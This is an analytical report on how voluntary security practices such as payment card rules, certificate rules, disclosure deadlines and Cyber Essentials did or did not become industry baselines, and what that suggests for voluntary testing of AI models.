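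Google's penalty applied only to new Entrust certificates. Those issued before the cut-off, which Google later set at November 12, 2024, would keep working until they expired. Anyone visiting a site with a newer one would see a full-page warning. Google advised website owners to switch to another issuer, and they had several months to do so. Apple also withdrew its trust in Entrust, according to DigiCert, a competitor that stood to gain customers.

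Entrust did not dispute the findings in its first response. Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, called the decision disappointing but wrote, "We understand what led us here." In January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to its competitor Sectigo (Entrust, 2025). Entrust said the sale would let it concentrate on other security products, but the timing makes the loss of trust a more likely reason.

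The case shows that the rules applied even to a large issuer that had supported them from the start, but also that a company can fall short for a long time before anyone acts. Browser makers have a reason to wait, because removing a major issuer forces thousands of website owners to find a new one. They could act when they did partly because issuers must report their mistakes in public. Without those reports, Google would have had a much harder time showing that the failures formed a pattern.

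### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in another company's software can warn users by publishing it at once, but this also helps attackers. Telling only the company avoids helping attackers, but the company may then take years to fix the flaw. A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details after a set time.

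Google did much to popularise the 90-day deadline. In 2014 it formed Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, and gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, had been using a 45-day deadline since 2000, but Google had the staff to find many serious flaws and was willing to publish them over the objections of other large companies. In January 2015 it revealed a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained publicly, and the next month Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a patch.

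Project Zero's deadline starts when it reports a flaw to a vendor, whether or not the vendor agrees. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the flaw while the vendor's customers are still exposed. The threat of publication gives vendors a strong incentive to hurry, but publication doesn't remove a vendor from the market. It also hurts users who had no say in how quickly the vendor worked.

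Google has a commercial interest in some of these disclosures. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), argued that Google benefits when its team damages confidence in competitors' products. He also noted that half the flaws listed under a new policy were in Google's own products, and that the team had to hold Google to the same standard to be credible.

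That policy, which Google began testing in July 2025, made it easier for outsiders such as customers and journalists to see which vendors are nearing their deadlines. Before the deadline arrives, Project Zero now announces that it has reported a flaw. Willis (2025) promised that these notices would contain no technical details that could help an attacker, but accepted that they might bring some vendors unwelcome attention. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

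International standards and laws have adopted the process for disclosing flaws but not Google's deadline. ISO/IEC 29147, which covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish warnings, first appeared in early 2014, before Google announced Project Zero. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor should investigate and fix flaws. Neither standard sets a fixed number of days.

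Since April 2024, British law has required makers of internet-connected consumer products to tell people how to report a flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and fix flaws without delay. From September 2026, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. These laws can bind a vendor that ignores researchers, but a vendor could obey them and still miss a 90-day deadline for fixing a flaw.

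On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to AI models, which help attackers find the same flaws independently and work out what a patch fixes almost as soon as the vendor releases it. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed since 2021 for users to install a patch. Its workload has grown too, because it now finds several flaws a week in some products where it used to find a few a year.

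Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. The vendors worried that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought that engineers might work on a minor flaw reported by Google before a worse one reported by someone else, and that vendors with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, Google chose to shorten the deadline gradually.

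Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The gap between the announcements is too short to tell whether Anthropic was following Google or both companies were reacting to the same problem. Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, pointed out that the shorter deadlines also apply to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic has promised to include a patch or another remedy with its reports where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before reporting many flaws to it.

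Finders don't always keep to their deadlines. Anthropic disclosed that some serious flaws it had reported were still unpublished after its 90-day limit, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Google has also made rare exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that no vendor could fix quickly. These exceptions may well have protected users, but a vendor that expects one has less reason to fix a flaw on time.

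### Who could make the others comply

| Practice | Who began it | Who could punish refusal | How long it took | What bound the stragglers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard | Visa, then the other card brands | Card brands, through merchants' banks | Six years from Visa's first rules to compliance by most of the largest US merchants | Fines, higher fees and the threat of losing card payments; in Nevada, also the law |
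| Secure software development | Microsoft | Federal agencies, as customers | Twenty years from Microsoft's rule to the first federal forms | Nothing government-wide since January 2026 |
| Website certificates | Browser makers and issuers | Browser makers | Just over seven months from adoption to taking effect | Browsers that reject the certificates |
| Flaw deadlines | CERT, then Google at larger scale | Whoever finds the flaw | Twelve years since Google's first deadline, and still changing | Publication; the law covers handling and reporting, not the 90 days |

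In all four cases a few large organisations started the practice, but their size alone was not enough to spread it. Microsoft was one of the world's biggest software companies, but reluctant suppliers adopted its method only when the government made it a condition of sale. Apple, by contrast, could impose the 398-day limit even though most certificate issuers had voted against it, because they could not sell certificates that Apple's devices would reject.

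Deadlines for fixing security flaws are a partial exception to the idea that a practice spreads only if someone can shut out companies that don't follow it. A vendor that ignores Project Zero's deadline can keep selling its product, but the flaw will be made public, and that prospect has been enough to get many vendors to comply. This pressure works only if whoever finds the flaw is willing to publish it even when doing so might harm users.

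Rules also seem to last longer when several organisations can enforce them separately. Several card brands can penalise a merchant, and a certificate issuer has to satisfy Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, so merchants and issuers would still be bound by the rules if one of these companies changed its policy. The federal attestation requirement depended on a single office, and a two-page memorandum ended it.

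## Which voluntary security programmes failed to become baselines?

The card and certificate rules are well known partly because they worked. At least four other voluntary security programmes in Britain and the United States have not become baselines. About one British business in twenty holds a Cyber Essentials certificate, more than a decade after the scheme began. Britain's code of practice for connected devices had little effect on most manufacturers, and Parliament later turned part of it into law. The American Secure by Design pledge gained about 300 signatories but lost both its leaders within a year. No product yet carries the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label the Biden administration announced in 2023.

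### Cyber Essentials

A Cyber Essentials certificate shows that an organisation has basic protections against common internet attacks. These protections cover five areas: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and malware protection. The scheme dates from 2014 and has two levels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. Both certificates last twelve months.

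Cyber Essentials therefore has a pass mark and an outside check, which the NIST framework lacks. UK central government also requires the certificate for contracts that involve personal data or certain IT products and services, according to *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate*, a page the software supplier Salesforce publishes for its customers.

Even so, only 5% of businesses held the certificate in late 2025, up from 3% a year earlier, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, Britain's technology department. The share rose from 21% to 35% among large businesses and from 5% to 12% among small ones. Only 17% of businesses recognised the scheme's name when interviewers mentioned it.

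The true share may be a little lower than the survey found, because some respondents may be wrong about whether their organisation is certified. CyberSmart, a security company, used official data to count 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, equal to about 3.3% of the 1.4 million businesses that have employees. Even that figure is slightly too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

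Cyber Essentials is growing from a low base. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* reports that assessors issued fewer than 500 certificates in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports a further 19% rise in the year to March 2025. If the number kept growing at 19% a year from its 2026 level, it would take about sixteen years to equal half the number of businesses with employees.

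In the DSIT survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, nearly five times the share that held a certificate. Most of these businesses apparently saw no need to get certified. The UK government says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, but this has not persuaded most of them either.

Cyber Essentials is effectively a baseline for bidders on some government contracts, but not for British business as a whole. Few customers ask for proof of security. Only 15% of businesses review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, although 48% of large businesses do. Some large buyers insist on certification. The NCSC reports that the wealth manager St. James's Place, for example, requires Cyber Essentials Plus from its partner firms. But a café or a plumber could trade for years without a customer mentioning the certificate.

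### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for makers of "internet of things" (IoT) products, such as internet-connected cameras, smartwatches and toys. The *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* has thirteen guidelines. Under the first three, makers should stop giving every device the same default password, provide a way to report flaws, and keep the software up to date.

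HP and Centrica Hive, a British maker of smart-home products, were the first to sign up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches “World First” IoT Code of Practice*. ITPro's *Tech firms sign up to government's IoT code of practice* also names Samsung, and reports that technology experts had criticised the government's plans earlier that year for "lacking teeth" because they were optional. In Mobile Marketing Magazine's *UK government gains support from HP and Centrica on IoT device security*, Margot James, the minister responsible, called the first pledges a "welcome first step" but said it was vital that other manufacturers follow.

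Most manufacturers were slow to change. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than one in ten device makers had a public way to report security flaws in 2018, and fewer than one in five in 2020. These figures are more useful than a list of signatories because they measure what companies did, but they cover makers around the world, many of which had little reason to read British guidance.

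The code had more influence on standards and law. In 2020 the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices that builds on the code. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its rules for devices took effect on April 29, 2024. Makers may no longer use universal default or easily guessed passwords. They must tell people how to report a flaw and state how long the product will receive security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

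The law draws on only three of the code's thirteen guidelines, and it weakens the one on updates. A maker has to say how long it will provide updates, but the law sets no minimum, so it can comply by stating a short period.

The code can reasonably be called a success. It gave officials and companies more than five years to work out which requirements were practical, and it led to a detailed standard that makers could use before there was a law. The government may also have intended the code as the first stage of legislation rather than an alternative to it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government was already developing regulation when it published the code.

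The code did not become a baseline while it was voluntary. Until April 2024, a manufacturer could ignore it and go on selling insecure devices without penalty. Companies changed their devices' passwords and published reporting addresses under threat of a fine, and some would probably never have done so otherwise. The code is therefore a good precedent for voluntary AI testing leading to legislation, but it gives little reason to expect testing to become a norm without legislation.

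### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked makers of business software to sign a pledge to improve their products' security. The first 68 signatories included Microsoft and Google, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*. They promised to work towards seven goals and to show measurable progress within a year of signing:

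- more use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
- fewer flaws of at least one common type, across the company's products;
- more customers installing security patches;
- a published policy that lets outsiders test for flaws and report them;
- prompt and accurate public records of the flaws in its products;
- better ways for customers to gather evidence of a break-in.

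The goals are specific, but each signatory could choose how to meet them and how to demonstrate that it had. CISA accepted action on all of a company's products, or on a few of them with a published plan for the rest. A company could therefore keep the pledge by turning on multi-factor authentication for every customer, or by adding it to a single product and announcing a schedule for the others.

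Companies reported on their own progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* page links to their reports, but the pledge did not assign an outside body to check them. The reports would also have been hard to compare, because companies did not have to use the same measures.

About 300 companies had signed by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who led the campaign, announced that they were leaving CISA. The first signatories' year to show results was due to end a few weeks later. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) linked the departures to the Trump administration's cuts at the agency, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the campaign's future was in doubt.

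Some companies had also been urging CISA to scale back its campaign, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). The article does not say whether any of them had signed the pledge. Their objections suggest that they felt some pressure from CISA, but it came from officials rather than from customers or competitors, so it was likely to weaken when the officials left.

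### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected household products, similar to the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Shoppers would scan a code on the label to find out, for example, how long the manufacturer promises security support. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees the programme, and private organisations called label administrators are to manage it with a network of testing laboratories.

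Amazon, Best Buy, Google, LG, Logitech and Samsung backed the label at its launch in January 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that the first labelled products should arrive later that year.

The Cyber Trust Mark programme ran into a dispute over who should lead it. The FCC had chosen UL Solutions, an American testing company, but paused the programme in June 2025 because UL was in a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. UL withdrew in December, and the FCC named a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, as the new lead administrator in April 2026. The FCC does not intend to pay for running the programme, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The administrators must share the costs, and ioXt accepts the risk of losing money.

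In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner now in charge, hopes to have labelled products in shops within a year. The FCC has not settled which security controls a product needs, how laboratories will test them, or how the public register will work, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The commission is also still asking how to monitor products after they go on sale and what to do about those that fall short, according to Geller (2026) in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*.

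The FCC is taking comments on these questions until December 23, 2026. One disagreement is over how often manufacturers should renew a product's certification. A committee of stakeholders recommended every five years to limit the burden on manufacturers, but FCC staff prefer every three because threats change quickly (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026).

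Manufacturers also have a legal reason to hesitate. According to the Wiley alert, the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. A camera maker that puts the label on its box makes a public claim about security, and a customer might cite that claim in a lawsuit after a break-in. The FCC expects the label to help sales, but nobody can know until shoppers see it.

Government purchasing could provide the first dependable demand for the label. An order President Trump signed in June 2025 calls for a rule by January 4, 2027 that would require connected consumer products sold to the federal government to carry it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order on Cybersecurity Rolling Back Some Prior Policies*. But the FCC is accepting replies to comments until January 7, so a rule that took effect on time would require a label that no manufacturer could yet obtain. The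 Air Force's C2 requirement for personal computers had the same problem.

### Sponsors, buyers and the power to exclude

The table sets these four programmes beside three that spread.

| Programme | Sponsor at launch | Buyers who insist on it | Who can shut out a company that refuses | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | UK government | Central government for some contracts, and some large companies | Those buyers | About 5% of UK businesses |
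| Connected-device code | UK government | No general requirement | Nobody before the 2024 law | Two or three companies at launch |
| Secure by Design pledge | CISA | No general requirement | Nobody | About 300 signatories |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Biden administration and FCC | Federal purchasing rule due January 2027 | Nobody yet | No labelled products |
| FIPS 140 | US government | Federal agencies | Those agencies | 181 modules in the process in November 2026 |
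| Payment card standard | Visa, then other card brands | Not needed | Card brands, through merchants' banks | Nearly two-thirds of the largest US merchants by September 2007 |
| Website certificate rules | Browser makers and issuers | Not needed | Browser makers | Issuers that the main browsers trust |

Governments launched all four programmes that have not become baselines, but the US government also launched FIPS 140, which did become one, so official sponsorship does not explain the difference. A lack of well-known corporate supporters doesn't explain it either, because Microsoft and Google signed the pledge at the start, and some of the largest device makers and retailers backed the Cyber Trust Mark. Their support required little of them at that stage and put no direct pressure on competitors.

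The power to exclude better explains which programmes became baselines. Card brands and browser makers could exclude companies that did not comply, but nobody could do anything comparable to a software company that refused to sign the pledge.

Cyber Essentials complicates this explanation because the British government can exclude bidders that lack the certificate. The scheme may have spread less than FIPS 140 because each certificate covers only the organisation that obtained it, whereas a module validated for federal agencies also reaches private customers. For it to spread, more than a million businesses would each need a reason to apply, and most of them don't bid for government contracts.

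The NIST framework is a clearer exception, because it spread among large companies even though few risked exclusion by ignoring it. A programme may not need the power to exclude anyone if it is cheap to follow and outsiders can't easily check compliance, but it can succeed in this way without companies changing much of what they do.

### Why a few cases cannot give a base rate

Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks tend to harden, which is a claim about the share of all such frameworks that become baselines. We cannot estimate that share from a handful of chosen cases, because people choose cases for reasons connected to how they turned out.

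Suppose governments and companies launch 100 voluntary programmes, and ten become baselines. People remember all ten successes because companies still follow them, but only ten of the 90 failures leave enough of a record to study. Someone who looked at every known case would find ten successes in twenty and conclude that half of all programmes succeed, when the true rate is one in ten.

Adding Cyber Essentials, the device code, the pledge and the Cyber Trust Mark makes the list less one-sided, but it still isn't a fair sample. All four had government sponsors and attracted press coverage. A trade association's standard that nobody adopted would probably have left much less evidence. To estimate properly how often voluntary programmes become baselines, a researcher would have to list every programme that began in a given period, whether or not it succeeded, and follow them all.

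The researcher would also need to decide when to judge the result. The NIST framework looked like a failure five years after its publication and a success after eleven, judged by what large companies told investors. Cyber Essentials is twelve years old, so being new no longer explains its low uptake well. It is too early to judge the Cyber Trust Mark, because manufacturers have not yet had the chance to adopt or refuse it.

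## What makes a voluntary practice costly to refuse?

A company that refuses a voluntary practice breaks no law, so whether it joins depends largely on the consequences of refusing. Card brands and browser makers could shut a company out of its market for refusing. Most voluntary programmes have nobody with that power, but a company that refuses may still lose government contracts, pay more for insurance, look worse than its competitors, prompt a stricter law or lose a lawsuit. Some of these pressures depend on how well a company does on a test, while others depend only on whether it takes part.

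### Buyers, gatekeepers and insurers

A procurement rule makes a sale depend on the practice. If validating a product costs $300,000, a vendor that makes $2 million a year in profit from federal customers will pay for it, but one that makes $50,000 probably won't. The rule therefore has the most effect on companies that already depend on the buyer. Other customers also get the validated product when the vendor sells everyone the same one, which helped FIPS 140 to spread. The buyer also has to enforce the rule when doing so is inconvenient, which the Air Force failed to do with C2.

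A gatekeeper controls something that a company needs to reach its customers. A certificate issuer that loses Chrome's trust can't simply look for other buyers, because nearly every website wants a certificate that works in Chrome. Gatekeepers can leave the checking to others. In the United States, an industry body accredits hospitals, and many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at a hospital without accreditation, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of quality ratings. A hospital can therefore need accreditation even if no law requires it. Excluding a company can be awkward for the gatekeeper too, as Google's slowness to drop Entrust suggests.

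Insurers pay for their customers' accidents, so they have a reason to demand precautions, but they can't easily see how careful a customer is. A test gives them something to check. In 1894 American fire insurers set up their own bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. If using a tested device cuts a factory's expected fire losses from $100,000 a year to $50,000, the insurer can take up to $50,000 off the premium without losing money. The factory will buy the device if it costs less than the discount.

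Insurance doesn't always seem to create this much pressure. Few British businesses hold the Cyber Essentials certificate, even though certified organisations reportedly make far fewer claims. Careful organisations may be more likely to apply, in which case certification prevents fewer claims than the comparison implies, and insurers should offer a smaller discount for it. Insurers need a long record of claims to estimate how many certification prevents. They had plenty of fires to learn from, but frontier models have caused very few disasters, so insurers would struggle to work out how much a government test reduces risk.

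### Copying others

Companies often can't judge whether a precaution is worth having, so they look at what others in their industry do. *The TJ Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit appeals court opinion, contains an unusually clear example. In March 1928, several tugs were towing barges north along the American coast in fair weather. One master, who had a forecast of rising wind and a falling barometer, took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three other tows followed him in. Their masters had received much the same forecast but were still undecided, and the opinion attributes their decision partly to the first master's example.

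It made sense for the other masters to copy the first, since he might have known something they didn't. But if he had misread the weather, they might well have repeated his mistake, so the four tows behind the breakwater did not represent four independent judgements. Similarly, twenty companies may follow a security practice that only two or three of them have studied.

Copying also protects the people who make the decision, because after a break-in a security chief can more easily defend having done what competitors did than having ignored them. This may be one reason so many large companies began to name NIST in their reports to investors. But imitation spreads the visible part of a practice most easily, since companies can copy only what they can see. They could read each other's statements about the framework, but couldn't find out how much of it each company had put into practice.

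### The threat of law

A company may join a voluntary programme because it expects a law otherwise. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who can either reach an agreement or wait to see whether legislation passes. They found that, with a single firm, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to cut pollution further when legislation is more likely.

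Suppose joining a programme costs a company 3, a law would cost it 10, and joining cuts the probability of the law from 0.5 to 0.1.

- If the company refuses, its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- If it joins, its expected cost is 3 + (0.1 × 10) = 4.

The company joins, and the law becomes less likely. In general, joining is worthwhile when it costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the fall in its probability. Here the product is 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is more than the 3 it costs to join. If the law initially had only a 0.2 chance of passing, joining could save the company at most 2, and it would refuse. A programme that depends on this threat can therefore lose its members when lawmakers lose interest in the law. The example assumes that the money spent on joining is wasted if the law passes anyway. If joining means the company has already done some of what the law requires, joining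 is more worthwhile than these figures suggest.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) examined the source of the threat of legislation. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether organising a campaign for a law is worth the cost, and if they organise, both sides lobby. When organising costs too much, consumers pose no threat and companies do nothing. When it costs very little, companies may be unable to afford enough voluntary action to keep consumers from campaigning. Voluntary action is most likely when the cost of organising is between these extremes.

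The researchers also tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate. Total American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions, after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. This supports the theory, but the federal government made information about toxic releases public from 1987, so it is hard to rule out that companies cut emissions out of embarrassment rather than fear of a law.

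When several companies face the same law, each can free-ride, because it benefits from the law's absence whether or not it helped to prevent it, as Dawson and Segerson (2003) point out in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. Suppose that five companies face the costs above and that each one that joins cuts the probability of the law by 0.08. If all five join, the probability falls to 0.1 and each has an expected cost of 4 instead of 5. But a company's own decision to join saves it only 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 and costs it 3, so none of them joins.

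Voluntary measures may prevent a law only if nearly the whole industry adopts them, which changes the incentives again. In experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*) found that fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. If four of the five companies have joined and the law becomes less likely only when the fifth does too, joining is worth 4 to the fifth company and costs it 3, so it joins. The first company has no such incentive, because joining alone would cost it 3 and achieve nothing. Companies therefore have a reason to sign together, and those that have signed have a reason to press the rest to join. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett accordingly favour antitrust rules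 that let companies coordinate their voluntary measures.

Britain carried out its threat to legislate after few device makers followed its voluntary code. If enough companies join a voluntary programme to prevent a law, legislation becomes less likely. This is in tension with Skadden's prediction that voluntary AI testing could lead to more federal oversight.

It is unclear whether the public gains or loses. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies and consumers can both end up better off than if they had fought over a law, because they save the cost of lobbying. But pollution can also end up further from the ideal level. Maxwell and colleagues mention a report that the chemical company Union Carbide had used its industry's voluntary programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

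### When silence looks bad

If buyers assume the worst about a company that won't reveal its test results, the company has a reason to reveal them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this incentive can lead a whole market to disclose without any law. The best company reveals its quality to stand out. Buyers then think less of the companies that remain silent, so the next best company reveals too, and so on. Dranove and Jin call this "unraveling".

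In a simple example, five firms have quality 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If a firm reveals its quality, which costs 1, buyers pay it a price equal to that quality. Buyers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they pay each one the average quality of the silent group.

| Round | Silent firms | Price of a silent firm | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | The firm at 10, which would keep 9, and the firm at 8, which would keep 7 |
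| 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 | The firm at 6, which would keep 5 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 3 | Nobody: the firm at 4 would keep 3, the same as by staying silent, and the firm at 2 would keep 1 |

The process stops when only the firms at 4 and 2 are still silent. Buyers know that both are poor but not which is worse. If revealing were free, the firm at 4 would reveal too, and buyers would know that the last silent firm was the one at 2. If revealing cost 3, only the best firm would do it.

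Unravelling never starts if the results are secret. The firm at 10 could pay 1 to take the test, but buyers still could not tell the five firms apart and would pay 6 for each. The firm would keep 5, instead of the 6 it would have kept by skipping the test.

Suppose instead that buyers can see which firms took the test but not their results. If buyers assume that any firm that refuses is the worst, refusing earns a firm 2 and taking the test earns it 6 − 1 = 5, so all five take it. If buyers infer nothing from a refusal, refusing earns 6 and no firm takes the test. Buyers' suspicion alone can therefore get every firm to take the test. But the firm at 2 gets the same reward as the firm at 10, so neither has a reason to improve.

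In real markets, firms often withhold information they are free to publish. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually didn't disclose their hygiene reports until the law required it. One reason is that customers are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the players receiving the information were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Computer buyers were similarly unsuspicious of products without an Orange Book rating.

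The theory also assumes that buyers will pay more for every improvement in quality, which is doubtful for some of the dangers that government testers look for. A company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' emails gains little from the model being less able to design nerve agents, because any victims would be other people. Developers might even prefer that they all stay silent, since evidence about one model's dangers could put people off all of them. Dranove and Jin use a similar argument to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

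Government officials could take the place of buyers. González (2011) modelled a regulator that can't tell clean firms from dirty ones and so taxes them all alike. A clean firm joins a voluntary agreement to prove it is clean and get a rebate. The firms left outside are then dirtier on average, which gives the cleanest of them a reason to join too. This process could continue even if the results were kept from the public, because the regulator sees them. For it to work with AI, officials would have to treat developers differently depending on their test results, and developers would have to know this.

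### Industry custom in court

Courts often have to decide whether a company was careful enough, and they can compare its conduct with what similar companies do. *The T.J. Hooper* is the classic American case on how much weight to give industry custom. Four tows sheltered behind a breakwater, but the tugs Montrose and Hooper kept going, and each lost a barge of coal in a gale off New Jersey. A government station had broadcast a warning of stronger winds that evening, but neither master heard it because their own radios were not working and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

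The owner could point out that most of its competitors hadn't equipped their tugs with radio receivers either. Only one towing line had. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice. But he added that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must have the final word. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on. Hand concluded that those who had thought a radio necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

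A company therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it did what everyone else did. The case also shows that a court could expect a precaution that only the more careful companies take. This supports Ropes & Gray's claim that voluntary frameworks can turn into standards of care.

But the facts were unusually favourable to the cargo owners. A receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and especially useful to a tug whose barges stretched half a mile behind it. The Montrose's master admitted that he would have sought shelter if he had heard a warning like the evening forecast. The Second Circuit could therefore trace the loss to the missing radio. It also held the barges' owner liable to the cargo owners, because the barges leaked and sound barges would probably have survived.

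### What counts as reasonable security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has used a similar idea of reasonableness against companies with poor security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said the hackers stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It sued Wyndham under a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required.

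The Third Circuit rejected that defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The legal test is whether a practice is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The court read this as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. A company isn't entitled to a precise list of required measures in advance, only to enough notice to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. Wyndham's was not a close case, because the FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points and had left factory passwords in place. The court took these allegations as true because the case had not gone to trial.

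A voluntary framework can matter in such a case because it helps to show that the industry knew about a precaution and considered it practical. *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), by the law firm Orrick, drew this lesson and advised companies to watch the FTC's earlier settlements and the "frameworks, and guidelines" that help to define reasonable security. Wyndham later settled under an order that requires a security programme and yearly audits for twenty years, according to the National Law Review's *Wyndham Settles Federal Trade Commission Charges*.

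The FTC had less success against LabMD, a medical laboratory. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring the company to overhaul its security to make it reasonable. The order banned no particular practice, so nobody could determine whether LabMD had obeyed it. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice. It traced the FTC's standard to "the common law of negligence" (quoted by the law firm Wiley in *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case*).

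Some lawyers worried that the ruling would cripple the FTC. Hartzog (2018), in a post with fellow privacy scholar Daniel Solove, called it narrow and expected the agency to keep building its standards case by case. The two rulings are compatible because a court can find a company's past conduct careless without a detailed rule, but an order about its future conduct has to be specific enough to enforce. A testing procedure for AI could supply those specifics, though it would be much harder to use this way if it were unpublished.

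### State laws that reward a recognised framework

Several states have written voluntary frameworks into their liability law. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 family of international standards both qualify. The business has to prove that it conformed, and if the framework is revised, it has a year to conform to the new version.

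Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year is narrower because it protects a business from punitive damages but generally not from paying for the harm itself. Texas passed a comparable limit in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

These laws reward companies that follow a framework but do not directly punish those that don't. Ohio's legislature wrote that its act does not set a minimum standard or make a business liable for failing to follow one. A company without a framework is worse off than a competitor that has the defence only if a breach leads to a lawsuit. The benefit is also uncertain, because the NIST framework has no pass mark and a court would have to decide whether meeting an easy target was enough to conform.

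A state could offer AI developers the same bargain for submitting their models for testing. It would have to decide whether a developer earned protection by taking the test or by fixing what the testers found. Protecting every developer that took the test would be simpler to administer, but it would also protect one that ignored a serious warning.

### Breaking a public promise

A company can also create a legal duty for itself by making a public promise. Wyndham told customers on its website that it protected their information with "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive because the company did not follow those practices. The deception claim was not part of the appeal, but the Third Circuit thought the promise was also relevant to unfairness, because customers who believed the promise had no reason to protect themselves by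 booking elsewhere.

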